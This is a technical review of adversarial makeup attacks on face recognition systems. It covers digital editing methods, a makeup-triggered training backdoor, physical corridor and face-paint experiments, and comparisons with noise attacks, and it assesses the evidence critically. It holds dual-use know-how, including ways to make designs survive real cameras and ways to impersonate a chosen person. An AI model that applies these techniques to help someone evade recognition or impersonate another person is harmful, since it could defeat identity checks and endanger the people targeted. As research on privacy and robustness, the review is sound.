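*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) replaces the reference photograph with a text description. The user supplies a portrait and a phrase such as "purple lipstick with purple eyeshadow". The method uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions, to measure whether an edit has moved the portrait closer to the phrase. It can do this because CLIP gives an image and a matching phrase similar embeddings.

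*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP2Protect as a two-step search through the latent codes of a pretrained image generator. A latent code is a compact list of numbers from which the generator produces an image. A small change to the code usually gives another plausible face, rather than the noise that often results from changing pixels directly. The search seeks a code whose image fits the text and deceives the surrogates, while a further term keeps the person recognisable to human viewers. The output is the image generated from that code.

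Sun and colleagues point out that a phrase does not fix the exact shade, strength or position of a cosmetic. They also found that CLIP2Protect lost most of the fine detail in a photograph. Its images scored 0.60 for structural similarity to the originals, compared with 0.79 for AMT-GAN. Part of the loss probably occurs because CLIP2Protect rebuilds the whole picture from a compact code. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), a later paper on protecting photographs by editing facial expressions, calls it an open challenge to combine CLIP-guided edits with an effective attack.

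### Makeup on a 3D map: 3DAM-GAN

In a reference photograph, hair may hide one eye or a shadow may darken one cheek. A generator that works on the flat image can copy the shadow as if it were blusher. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with 3DAM-GAN, which also takes a user's photograph and a makeup reference.

The software fits a standard 3D face model to both photographs and unwraps each face into a flat map, rather like peeling the label off a tin. For a point at (x, y, z) on the face, the map coordinates are

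v = α₁ · arctan(x/z) + β₁

u = α₂ · y + β₂

The constants α and β scale and position the map. The angle arctan(x/z) gives the point's position around the head, and y gives its height, so the left corner of the mouth lands in about the same place on every map, whatever the person's pose or expression. Where part of the reference face is hidden or in shadow, the generator can use the mirrored area from the other side. The generator transfers the makeup from the reference map to the user's map, and the software wraps the new map around the user's original 3D face to render the output. The attack loss uses several surrogates, as in AMT-GAN.

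The method needs an accurate 3D fit, because a poor one would misplace the makeup. It also relies on the makeup being symmetrical, because mirroring would lose any deliberate differences between the two sides.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such protective techniques, describes 3DAM-GAN as a way to evade recognition across camera angles. The 3D map helps the software place makeup correctly in one photograph, but that is not enough to evade recognition from other angles, because each output keeps the pose of the original and an embedding can change when the head turns.

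### Diffusion models: DiffAM

By 2024, diffusion models could produce more realistic images than GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. To edit a photograph, software partly converts it to noise, then has the model reconstruct it with the desired change.

DiffAM, by Sun and colleagues, takes a user's photograph and a makeup reference. It first removes the makeup from the reference, which is easier than adding a precise style because the phrases "face with makeup" and "face without makeup" are enough to guide the removal. This produces a pair of pictures of the same person, y with makeup and ŷ without. The difference between their CLIP embeddings represents the makeup style, largely separated from the person's other features.

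A second diffusion model then learns to change the user's photograph in the same direction:

L_dir = 1 − cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(y) − E(ŷ) )

Here E is CLIP's image encoder. The loss is zero when the change from x to x′ has the same direction as the change from ŷ to y. Histogram matching sets the strength and colour of the makeup, and the attack loss pulls the face towards the target.

The researchers limited how much noise the software added because a diffusion model forms the broad layout of a face early and the makeup late. With a limit of 60 steps, FID was 26.1, but with 200 steps, facial features drifted and FID rose to 47.3.

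In tests by Sun and colleagues, DiffAM's average success rate on the unseen recogniser was 77.9%, compared with 64.9% for CLIP2Protect and 52.8% for AMT-GAN. The makeup style again made little difference, with five references giving rates between 76% and 79%. One weakness is that DiffAM must be fine-tuned for each target. Wang and colleagues, who later developed Flux-Guard, add that makeup methods in general can produce conspicuous styles and still transfer poorly to some recognisers.

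### Recoverable makeup

A photograph that no recogniser can match to its owner won't work for services the owner wants to use, such as face login. *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a reversible form of makeup protection. Its system, RMT-GAN, includes a recovery network designed to remove the adversarial changes from the protected photograph, so that an authorised recogniser can identify the owner again.

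RMT-GAN also changed how the target is chosen. The software measures the distances between the user's 68 facial landmarks and those of each available reference face, then picks a face at random from the closest 20%. That face supplies both the makeup and the target identity. The table gives average success rates on two sets of photographs.

| Method | Target | CelebA-HQ | LADN |
|---|---|---|---|
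| AMT-GAN | Fixed | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| RMT-GAN | Fixed | 41.6% | 56.1% |
| RMT-GAN | Chosen for each user | 66.9% | 88.9% |

RMT-GAN did slightly worse than AMT-GAN when the targets were fixed, so its whole advantage came from choosing easier targets. Even before any attack, 11.9% of the pairs with chosen targets matched on LADN, compared with 3.0% of those with fixed targets. The experiment both chose targets with a similar face shape and copied the target's own makeup, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. Choosing an easy target helps someone who only wants to hide in their own photographs, but it is not an option for an impersonator who needs to match a particular person.

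The evidence for recovery is incomplete. Liu and colleagues showed that recovered photographs matched the target about as rarely as the originals did, but a photograph that matched nobody would also pass this test. Their results table does not include how often the recovered photograph matches its owner, which is the important measurement. Recovery also creates a security risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a trusted party can reverse the protection, an adversary can try to do the same.

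### The 2026 methods: Flux-Guard and Adv-TGD

Two methods from June 2026 go beyond makeup. Flux-Guard edits a photograph according to a text prompt, which can specify lipstick or eyeshadow, but also glasses, a new hair colour or closed eyes. The image model FLUX.1 makes the edit in a marked region and keeps the rest close to the original. In the last few generation steps, Flux-Guard adjusts the image's latent code to bring the face closer to a target face, as measured by three surrogate face recognisers. The edited photograph should then match the target.

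Flux-Guard varies the strength of the attack according to the visible damage. If p measures the difference between the attacked image and the same edit without an attack, the weight on the attack loss is

ω = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + e^(20(p − 0.3)))

The adaptive weight is 0.98 at p = 0.1, which prioritises the attack, and 0.07 at p = 0.5, which prioritises image quality. It acts as a soft limit on the overall visible change rather than a hard limit on each pixel. Removing it cut the attack's success rate on FaceNet from 62.9% to 46.5%.

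Flux-Guard's weakness as a makeup attack is that its adversarial changes can extend beyond the makeup. The mask confines the requested edit but not the later adjustment of the latent code, so some of the effect could come from subtle changes elsewhere on the face.

*ADV-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) alters the structure of the face itself. The method takes one photograph of the source person and one of the target. A vision-language model describes the target's hair, accessories and general appearance, and the method uses this description as a prompt. It then trains a small add-on to the image model Stable Diffusion for that pair alone, in 65 steps. A mask covers the main facial features and the pixels that most affect the surrogates' scores. The output keeps the original background but has a different jawline, eye shape and skin texture.

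The identity part of the loss fixes the problem with simple averaging:

L_id = (1/K) Σ_k max( 0, τ_k + Δ − s_k )

For surrogate k, s_k is the similarity to the target, τ_k is the match threshold and Δ is a small safety margin. With a threshold of 0.30 and a margin of 0.05, a surrogate adds nothing to this loss term once its similarity reaches 0.35, so the optimiser can then lower the term only through the surrogates that still reject the match. Another term reduces the similarity to the source person, which the attack losses of AMT-GAN, DiffAM and Flux-Guard don't include. Without that term, success in one test dropped from 91.0% to 84.6%.

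Adv-TGD averaged 85.9% success across the four recognisers, but it took about 88 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor because every pair needs its own training. It can also reshape the jaw, which no cosmetic can do, so its success rate is weak evidence of what makeup alone could achieve.

### Privacy protection and impersonation

Most of these papers describe the technique as protection for people who post photographs online. Hu and colleagues, for example, want to stop unauthorised recognisers from linking photographs to social media profiles. Digital makeup suits this use because the user controls the image file before uploading it and does not need access to the recogniser or its database. Many people would also accept makeup in their own portraits, whereas few would post a portrait covered in visible noise.

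*AuraMask* treats the recogniser's operator as the adversary, as do Zhang and colleagues. They list Adv-Makeup among privacy filters, although Yin and colleagues presented it as an attack. Ahmadieh and Karimian's paper has "impersonation attacks" in its title but opens with the privacy risks of face recognition.

The attack loss contains only a photograph of a target, t, so the software works the same way whatever the user's motive. If t is a stranger's face, the edited photograph may hide the identity of the person in it, but if t is a bank customer's face, it might pass a remote identity check that accepts uploaded files. Even protective use may affect the target, because a recogniser could link that person to photographs of someone else. Lyu and colleagues propose drawing targets from an authorised set, which would avoid this problem if the people in the set had agreed.

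Matching a target is also a poor measure of privacy, because a photograph that matches the target can still match its owner. Wang and colleagues ran a more relevant test of Flux-Guard by searching a database that contained both the users' own identities and the targets, and counting how often the target came first. The table compares the results with those of the usual one-to-one test on CelebA-HQ photographs.

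| Method | Matched the target | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP2Protect | 61.9% | 21.4% |
| DiffAM | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Flux-Guard | 86.5% | 58.5% |

For DiffAM, someone other than the target came first in two thirds of the searches. The results do not identify who that was, but the person photographed is the most obvious candidate. The high success rates in these papers therefore overstate how well the makeup hides people. A better test of privacy would report how often the person photographed still appears near the top of the search results.

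Protection is also harder than impersonation in practice. If each protected photograph has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that ten all work is only 11%, and one failure may be enough to identify the person. An impersonator with the same 80% chance per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Zhang and colleagues note that the owner cannot update a photograph's protection after release, while the recogniser's operator can change models or process the image to remove the attack.

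### Makeup as a hidden trigger: MakeupAttack

The methods so far leave the recogniser unchanged. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) instead uses makeup to plant a backdoor in it during training. A backdoored model works normally until it receives an image containing a particular trigger, then gives an answer the attacker chose in advance.

The attacker adds generated makeup to 10% of the training photographs and relabels them all as one target person. The model learns to recognise people correctly from the other 90%, but it also learns to associate the makeup with the target. Afterwards, the attacker can add the makeup to anyone's photograph, and the model should identify that person as the target.

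If every altered photograph had the same makeup, the images might form an obvious cluster in the model's internal features. The software therefore picks a reference style for each photograph from a small set, using the one that shares the most statistical information with the photograph. At test time, the attacker uses only the style that the model was trained on most often. The altered images passed several standard backdoor checks.

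Sun and colleagues tested three networks on two collections of celebrity photographs. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of images from the smaller collection and 99.8% from the larger, or 98% on average. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed within about half a percentage point of the clean models' average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. Simple visible triggers, such as a small patch in the image, worked at least as well on average, but a person checking the training data is more likely to notice them than makeup.

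The researchers call the attack black-box because the attacker only queries the model and alters training data. Their full method seems to require more than that, because it periodically fine-tunes the makeup generator on the partly trained model's embeddings, which would normally require gradients from the model. A version without this fine-tuning still succeeded on 95.4% and 99.7% of images, so an attacker who can alter the training data may need nothing else.

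The tested models were classifiers that chose among 62 people in one collection and 270 in the other. The 98% figure may not carry over to recognisers that compare embeddings, because the attacker would need the face with makeup to match a stored photograph rather than be assigned a particular label. The generator also added the makeup to the test images digitally, whereas an attacker at a live camera would have to activate the backdoor with real cosmetics.

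## Optimised makeup worn by real people

An attacker facing a live camera has to wear the makeup design instead of editing an image file. Few researchers have tested this with real cosmetics. The most informative experiment is still the 2021 corridor test by Guetta and colleagues, in which optimised makeup almost completely stopped ArcFace from recognising 20 people.

### What changes between the design and the camera

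The first errors come from applying makeup by hand. Many cosmetics are partly transparent, so one product can produce different colours on different skin. A makeup artist copying a picture must also judge colour and position by eye. When each pixel covers about 1.4 millimetres of skin, a 3-millimetre slip moves an edge by about two pixels, which hardly affects a broad area of colour but would ruin a fine pattern.

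Lighting also changes how the makeup's colours appear on camera. A ceiling lamp brightens some parts of the face and shades others, and a warm bulb shifts every colour towards orange. The camera's automatic colour correction removes only some of these differences. A person walking along a corridor may pass through several kinds of light within seconds.

Camera angle changes the design's shape in the image. Alignment corrects for a head tilted towards one shoulder, but it can't fully undo a turn to the side, which hides part of the face and narrows the rest. A flat patch of skin that directly faces the camera looks about 30% narrower after the head turns 45 degrees.

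Cameras capture less detail from faces that are farther away. The system in the corridor test accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, which it had to enlarge to 112 by 112 for ArcFace. In the smallest faces, each original pixel covered a patch of skin about a centimetre wide.

Video compression discards still more fine detail, along with small colour differences, to save space. The corridor cameras recorded ten frames a second in full high definition, at no more than 1,280 kilobits per second. An average frame of two million pixels had at most 128 kilobits, or about 0.06 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in an uncompressed image.

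Poor conditions generally help someone trying to dodge recognition, because a dark, blurred or sideways frame may fail to match even without makeup. They hinder an impersonator, whose face must still resemble a particular person. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020), a large study of changes too subtle for people to notice, found that impersonation became harder or even impossible when the attacker had to allow for different poses and surroundings.

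### Designs that tolerate errors

The simplest way to allow for errors in applying makeup by hand is to limit the design to colours and shapes that a person can reproduce. Another is to blur the design during optimisation. Attacks that depend on a sharp edge then fail at that stage, so the optimisation favours designs that still work when an edge is soft or slightly out of place.

Researchers can also simulate the changes that the camera and surroundings will cause. The standard method, expectation over transformation, applies random changes to each candidate image and averages the attack loss:

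L_robust = (1/N) Σ_i L_attack( T_i(x′) )

Each T_i might rescale the image x′, rotate it or change its brightness. A design with a low average loss works under many of these changes. Transforming a flat image imitates a turning head poorly, so some methods use a 3D face. Wei and colleagues describe one such method, Face3DAdv, which simulates the face's shape and texture along with the viewpoint and lighting, and concentrates on the physical changes that matter most. *ImU*, by An, Yao and colleagues, aims for impersonation through style changes that makeup can reproduce and that stay consistent across pictures of the attacker in different poses and conditions.

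Another safeguard is to keep optimising after the attack first succeeds. If a design brings the similarity only just below the threshold, a small error in applying the makeup can push it back above. A wider margin allows for such errors but usually requires more visible makeup.

Makeup designed to work in many conditions will usually be less effective in any one of them than makeup designed for that condition alone.

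### A corridor with two cameras

Guetta and colleagues used none of these simulations. They started with a frontal photograph of each participant and used FaceNet as the surrogate model. To find which parts of the face most influenced FaceNet's decision, they calculated the gradient of this loss:

L = max( 0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8 )

f(a) is the embedding of the photograph, f(p) is that of another photograph of the participant, and f(n) is that of a photograph of a stranger. The formula is FaceNet's training loss with the two distances swapped. Lowering it moves the photograph's embedding away from that of the participant's other photograph and towards the stranger's.

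The researchers then used an ordinary virtual-makeup program to add makeup to the photograph, mainly in the most influential area, recalculated the gradient and repeated the process. To keep the result natural, they used only everyday colours and conventional techniques, and stopped as soon as FaceNet no longer recognised the participant. A person chose and applied the makeup, using the gradient as a guide to where it should go. This produced designs that a makeup artist could copy.

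The ten men and ten women were aged 20 to 28. The recognition system stored two bare-faced photographs of each participant, along with web photographs of the thousands of people in the LFW dataset. Two cameras filmed the corridor from different angles and in different light. Each participant walked along it once without makeup, once with the optimised makeup, and once with random natural-looking makeup. A makeup artist copied both designs from digital pictures.

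The target model, ArcFace, recognised all 20 participants in the digital pictures with random makeup and none in those with optimised makeup. The table gives the average share of video frames in which ArcFace recognised the participants, counting only frames where the system detected a face.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Optimised makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
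| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The fall to 1.22% came from failed matching rather than failed detection, because the rate only includes frames in which a face was detected. ArcFace never recognised 12 of the 20 participants in optimised makeup, and the highest rate for any participant was 5.2%.

In practice, whether the system raises an alert matters more than how many frames it recognises. The system raised an alert after recognising someone in seven frames, and a typical walk produced roughly 100 usable frames across the two cameras. It therefore identified every participant when they wore no makeup, even though it missed more than half of the frames. Random makeup cut the share of frames recognised by 14 points but prevented alerts for only one person, while optimised makeup prevented them for everyone. With optimised makeup, the participant who came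 closest to triggering an alert was a man whose reported percentages correspond to six recognised frames on one camera, one fewer than required.

### Why the random makeup matters

Comparing optimised makeup only with no makeup would not show whether the optimisation mattered, because the stored photographs showed bare faces and any visible makeup might have reduced the match. The random designs control for this, using the same people, corridor, cameras and artist.

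Guetta and colleagues measured the colourfulness of the difference between each digital picture with makeup and the same picture without it. The average was slightly higher for random makeup (2.85) than for optimised makeup (2.64), so a greater amount of colour cannot easily explain the optimised makeup's stronger effect.

Recognition was 46.4 points lower with optimised makeup than with bare faces. Random makeup accounted for 13.8 points of that drop, which leaves 32.5 points for the design. Treating each participant as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 40 points for the effect of the design. Optimised makeup also reduced recognition more than random makeup did for all 20 participants. If the two kinds were equally effective, the chance of that would be about one in a million.

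The control has some weaknesses. The intensity scores describe the digital designs, so they would miss any difference in how heavily the artist applied the two kinds. Guetta and colleagues do not say whether the artist knew which designs were optimised. A colourfulness score also ignores how much of the face the makeup covers and whether it changes the apparent shape of a feature. Each participant wore only one random design, so the test compares optimised makeup with a typical random choice, not with the best of many. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for the difference between 33.73% and 1.22%.

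### How far the corridor result extends

Each participant walked once in each condition, and recognition can vary a lot between walks. For example, ArcFace recognised one woman without makeup in 61% of frames from the first camera and 39% from the second. With random makeup, her rate fell to 42% on the first camera and rose to 66% on the second. Her makeup was the same for both cameras, so small differences in pose, pace or expression probably caused much of this change. Averaging over 20 people reduces the problem, but the rate for any one person is unreliable.

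The low recognition rate without makeup is a more serious limitation. If bare faces often fell below the threshold, many of the successful matches were probably close to it, and a modest change could have prevented them. The same makeup might therefore work less well at a bright entrance where people look straight into a good camera. However, the optimised designs also defeated ArcFace on all 20 digital portraits, so their effect did not depend entirely on poor video.

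The threshold may also have helped the attack. Guetta and colleagues required a cosine distance below 0.42, or a similarity above 0.58. This is stricter than the similarity thresholds of 0.18 to 0.47 that Parlayıcı and colleagues found for four recognisers at a false-accept rate of 1%. Guetta and colleagues set their threshold using LFW but do not give its false-accept rate. With a looser threshold, ArcFace would have recognised more frames in all three conditions, but the results do not show how many of those frames would have had optimised makeup.

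The study also tested only one target model, ArcFace, which may not have been independent of the attack. The sentence that gives the surrogate's threshold, 0.368, names ArcFace, although the surrogate is FaceNet everywhere else in the paper. This is probably a slip. If the researchers did revise the makeup until ArcFace failed, the attack used feedback from its target, and the perfect transfer between the digital tests would be much less surprising.

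Guetta and colleagues tested 20 people in their twenties, who cannot represent everyone a public camera records. Makeup sits differently on older skin, and the colours that look natural depend on skin tone, which the study does not report. The researchers argue that natural makeup would not arouse suspicion, but they report no test with human observers. Observers might also react differently to the same makeup on a man than on a woman.

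### Lin and colleagues: a classifier of eight colleagues

In *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tried to design an attack that tolerates human error. They used a CycleGAN, in which one generator adds makeup and another removes it, and trained the pair with the same kind of cycle as AMT-GAN. An additional loss trained the generator that adds makeup to deceive a classifier based on the VGG-16 neural network.

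The classifier knew only eight people, all colleagues in the researchers' laboratory. It identified 98.41% of test photographs correctly. The attack was white-box.

They blurred each generated image before showing it to the classifier, to imitate the soft edges and misplaced colour of makeup applied by hand. For dodging, the attack loss was

L_adv = max( Z_own − Z_other, −κ )

Here Z_own is the classifier's raw score for the attacker and Z_other is its highest score for anyone else. With κ set to 5, the loss keeps falling until another person's score is five points above the attacker's. The generator therefore had to produce a clear error instead of stopping when the two scores were nearly equal. Guetta and colleagues used no such margin, but their designs still transferred well.

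In the physical dodging test, the attacker wore the makeup in front of a phone camera. The classifier identified him correctly in 0% of frames and as one particular colleague in 34%. The makeup on his face visibly differed from the digital design, so the attack worked at least once despite imperfect application.

The impersonation results are harder to interpret because the text and a picture caption describe them differently. Lin and colleagues write that the attack reached "accuracies of 84% and 96%" against two versions of the classifier, but the caption gives these figures as the rates at which the classifier identified the attacker as himself. If the caption is right, the figures are not success rates, and probably measure how often the classifier recognised him without makeup. Lin and colleagues also mark some attempts to impersonate specific colleagues as failures.

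Even the clear 0% result is weak evidence about face recognition in general. It comes from one attacker, with no random-makeup control, so ordinary makeup might have caused some or all of the errors. The target was also a classifier with a fixed list of people, as in the MakeupAttack tests, not a recogniser that compares embeddings. It had trained on hundreds of photographs of each person, and a deployed recogniser rarely has that many.

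### Adv-Makeup: eye shadow on a temporary tattoo

For the physical test of Adv-Makeup, Yin and colleagues turned the generated eye shadow into temporary tattoos and stuck them around the wearers' eyes instead of applying makeup by hand.

Twenty people, balanced by gender and age, tried to impersonate 20 targets picked at random from a makeup dataset. The test used the commercial services Face++ and Microsoft. It was harder than the corridor experiment in one respect, because the goal was impersonation.

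Adv-Makeup had a higher average success rate than an adversarial hat sticker and adversarial glasses on both services. Yin and colleagues also report that it remained the most stable of the three when the wearer's head turned. But they present the success rates only as curves across confidence thresholds, without exact figures or the services' false-accept rates, so it is difficult to judge how dangerous the attack would be.

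*RSTAM* (2022) is much less favourable to Adv-Makeup, calling it ineffective against commercial recognisers and on low-resolution faces. The paper proposes a competing attack that uses a portable printer, so its researchers had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier work. The two judgements may also reflect different standards, since an attack can do better than a hat and glasses and still fail at the threshold a commercial service recommends.

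The tattoo preserves the design more faithfully than a brush would, so the test covers how the camera and head movement affect the design, but not errors in applying cosmetics. Yin and colleagues considered the eye shadow less noticeable than the hat and the glasses, whereas Guetta and colleagues thought the patch would look suspicious. They could both be right, because makeup can be less noticeable than a patterned hat and still look suspicious compared with natural makeup.

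### Physical tests from 2026

A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeats the corridor experiment with natural-looking optimised makeup. The direct evidence for such makeup on real faces is therefore mostly five years old and comes from small groups. Two studies from 2026 tested related disguises.

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked how people could deceive face recognisers without knowing how they work. They began with 120 ideas and tested 50 in the laboratory, of which 19 succeeded. From these they made seven disguises. Fourteen people wore them past cameras in a corridor, a hall and a controlled entrance, and 39 people took part in a larger test at the entrance.

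Face recognition performed so poorly in the corridor and hall that the researchers used only the entrance for the larger test. The low rate for bare faces in the 2021 experiment may therefore be typical of corridors rather than a fault in that system. Petrelli and colleagues found that some of their disguises performed worse than similar objects had in earlier research. They suggest that the calculated pattern matters more than the object that carries it, whether a mask, glasses or makeup. The difference between random and optimised makeup in the corridor test is consistent with this.

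*Adversarial Camouflage* tested optimised patterns directly, but with conspicuous face paint. The optimiser adjusted the colour, width and angle of stripes and chevrons to find one pattern to work on any face. Painters then applied three patterns, one of them random, to 20 people. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, including some without paint, and tested ten recognisers on them. They had also used an image generator to add the patterns to web photographs of other people. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten recognisers in each test, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

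| Pattern | Simulated on web photographs | Painted on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |
| Optimised, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |

The strongest pattern lost most of its effect on real faces. Imprecise painting may be only a small part of the reason, because small digital changes to the patterns' colour, width and angle usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The new photographs were also sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easier than on the web photographs. The paint still moved the similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not past it.

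The results also depended on the recogniser. In 2026, the strongest pattern of bold, optimised paint reduced accuracy to 55% and 49% on two versions of FaceNet, but accuracy stayed at 95% on a 100-layer network. A network of the same general type had recognised almost nobody wearing natural, optimised makeup in the 2021 corridor experiment.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Each 2021 design was made for one person's face, which should make it stronger than a pattern meant for everybody. The 2021 system also used compressed video and a strict threshold, whereas the 2026 researchers used good photographs and set each threshold to suit those photographs. Separating these explanations would require testing personal designs on current recognisers, with both compressed video and good photographs, at a stated false-accept rate.

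Informal reports suggest that the threshold matters. Several people in the 2026 study said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, and the researchers suspect that phones use a particularly strict threshold because a false match would be so serious.

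## How makeup compares in strength with FGSM and PGD

An attacker who edits an image file can use either makeup or FGSM or PGD noise, but the noise cannot be worn in front of a camera. If the attacker has the model's parameters, noise almost always succeeds, so makeup can at best equal it. Against an unseen face recogniser, makeup that covers the whole face usually succeeds more often than plain FGSM or PGD, though few published tests are fair to the noise methods. There seems to be no direct comparison for deepfake detectors.

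### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives both attackers the same access to the model, because a white-box success rate for noise is not comparable with a transfer success rate for makeup. Both attacks should also use the same goal, photographs, target people and threshold. In one test by Lyu and colleagues, 19.2% of the unaltered photographs already matched the target person, so an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed 19.2% of the time.

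The size of the change is harder to equalise. A limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel would rule out most lipstick, but noise that changed every pixel as much as lipstick does would ruin the photograph. Researchers can instead restrict both attacks to the same area, but then the noise loses its main advantage, which is that it can change more pixels.

Visibility would be a better common limit, if people judge how suspicious each image looks. Both images should then go through the same alignment, resizing and compression, because these steps can erase fine noise while leaving broad areas of colour intact.

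### A linear example

The linear model that explains FGSM also shows what makeup gains and loses. Suppose a crop of 112 by 112 pixels supplies 37,632 colour values between 0 and 1, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Every weight has size 0.001, but some are positive and some negative. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves every value in the most damaging direction, so the score shifts by

37,632 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.18

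PGD would end at the same point, because the gradient of a linear model never changes.

Suppose makeup changes a tenth of the values, 3,763 of them, by 0.2 each. If every change has the right sign, the score shifts by 3,763 × 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.75. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.001 × 0.2 × √3,763, or about 0.012. The same amount of makeup shifts the score about 60 times as far when the signs are right.

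The example also shows why "the same size" is ambiguous. The makeup's largest change is more than six times that of the noise, and its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is twice that of the noise. But its average change over the whole crop is smaller, at 0.020 compared with 0.031.

Real makeup varies smoothly across the skin, so it can't reverse direction at every pixel, and its effect lies between 0.012 and 0.75. Suppose each colour channel has to change by the same amount throughout a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which is about 1.4 centimetres wide on the skin. If the signs of the weights vary at random within the patch, most of the 100 contributions cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about 8. Choosing the better direction for each of the roughly 38 patches then shifts the score by about 0.06. If all the weights within each patch have the same sign,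 the shift is the full 0.75. Makeup should therefore work best against a network that responds to broad features, such as the shape of an eyebrow, rather than to fine texture.

Actual recognisers respond to fairly broad changes. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM for dodging at two resolutions. For the smooth version, they calculated the noise on a 64 by 64 grid and enlarged it to the full 256 by 256. They also tried both spreading the noise evenly and concentrating it on the face, with the same average budget of 16 levels. The rates below are for aligned crops and recognisers the attack had not used.

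| Noise | Spread evenly | Concentrated on the face |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 38.4% | 86.0% |
| Smooth | 31.5% | 87.6% |

Smoothing weakened the attack by seven points when the noise covered the photograph evenly, but did not weaken it when the noise was concentrated on the face. This is encouraging for makeup, which is smooth and confined to the face. However, concentrating the noise raised its peak to 32 levels, and each grid point still covered only about 3 millimetres of skin. The noise could also take any colour, so it was less constrained than makeup.

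Some smoothing of adversarial noise can improve its transfer to unseen models. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that limiting noise to low and middle spatial frequencies raised success against an unseen recogniser from 31% to 61% for FGSM, and from 17% to 79% for MI-FGSM. Broad patterns may depend less on the details of one network. If so, part of makeup's advantage in transfer tests could come from its smoothness, and noise can be made smooth too.

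### When the attacker has the model

*Benign Adversarial Attack* (Sang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared FGSM with ordinary makeup on the same ArcFace model. The makeup, added digitally by a makeup-transfer network, was not designed to deceive the recogniser. The FGSM attack was apparently white-box. The table gives the fall in the share of photographs that ArcFace matched to the right person.

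| Attack | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 5.1% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| FGSM | 98.5% | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| Makeup, then FGSM | 98.7% | 99.4% | 96.9% |

The gap is very large, but it mostly reflects optimisation, since only one of the two attacks used the model. Sang and colleagues do not state the noise budget for this test. They conclude that makeup and noise work better together, which is doubtful for AgeDB-30. Four stronger noise attacks all reached exactly 96.0% on that dataset, probably because ArcFace had recognised only 96% of the original photographs. If so, no attack could exceed 96% by the paper's formula, and the researchers may have calculated the combined attack's 99.4% differently.

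*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared PGD with optimised patterns on glasses frames, face masks, and stickers on the cheeks and forehead. It did not test makeup, but it similarly compared a faint change across the whole image with a strong change in a small area. PGD could alter each pixel by up to 8 levels, while the patterns could use the full range of 255. The researchers added all the changes digitally and ran PGD for 40 steps and the other attacks for 200.

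The first tests used five classifiers, each choosing among 100 known people. The table gives the average dodging rates. In the middle column, the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training photographs and used surrogate models instead. In the last column, the attacker had full access but needed one pattern that worked on 20 faces.

| Attack | Full access | Transfer | One pattern for 20 faces |
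|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.8% | 75.6% | 10.4% |
| Glasses | 99.2% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Stickers | 97.4% | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| Face mask | 99.6% | 27.6% | 70.6% |

Confining an attack to a small area did not weaken it when the attacker had full access to the model, but PGD was much more successful without that access. This order partly reversed on recognisers that compare embeddings, which Tong and colleagues tested with 100 photographs at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. On the VGGFace recogniser, transferred PGD succeeded on 26% of photographs, stickers on 56%, masks on 67% and glasses on 79%. On FaceNet, PGD and glasses were almost level at 55% and 54%, while masks reached 62% and stickers only 13%.

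These results suggest that the eye area is a better place for a transferable attack than the cheeks and forehead, and that a small strong pattern can sometimes beat PGD. Eye makeup would probably work less well than the glasses, which could have any colour at any pixel.

The face mask succeeded on groups of 20 faces with a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours, which is much closer to makeup in texture than PGD noise is. Worn makeup has to work across many video frames, but this is easier than the mask's test because frames of one person vary less than photographs of 20 people.

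### Transfer between face recognisers

The main comparisons in makeup papers test impersonation by transfer. They all use the same four recognisers, with each in turn as the unseen target. The table gives the averages at a nominal false-accept rate of 1%. TIP-IM is noise designed to protect photographs of faces. LADN is a collection of portraits from makeup research, and CelebA-HQ contains celebrity photographs.

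| Tests and photographs | No attack | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | TIP-IM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN | DiffAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Makeup paper, LFW | – | 3.8% | 9.5% | 9.3% | – | 13.2% | – | – |
| Adv-Makeup paper, LADN | – | 12.7% | 28.9% | 29.1% | – | 44.8% | – | – |
| 3DAM-GAN paper, LADN | 19.2% | 44.7% | 42.7% | 50.2% | 28.5% | 58.7% | 81.0% | – |
| 3DAM-GAN paper, CelebA-HQ | 4.5% | 22.9% | 19.8% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 40.7% | 52.1% | – |
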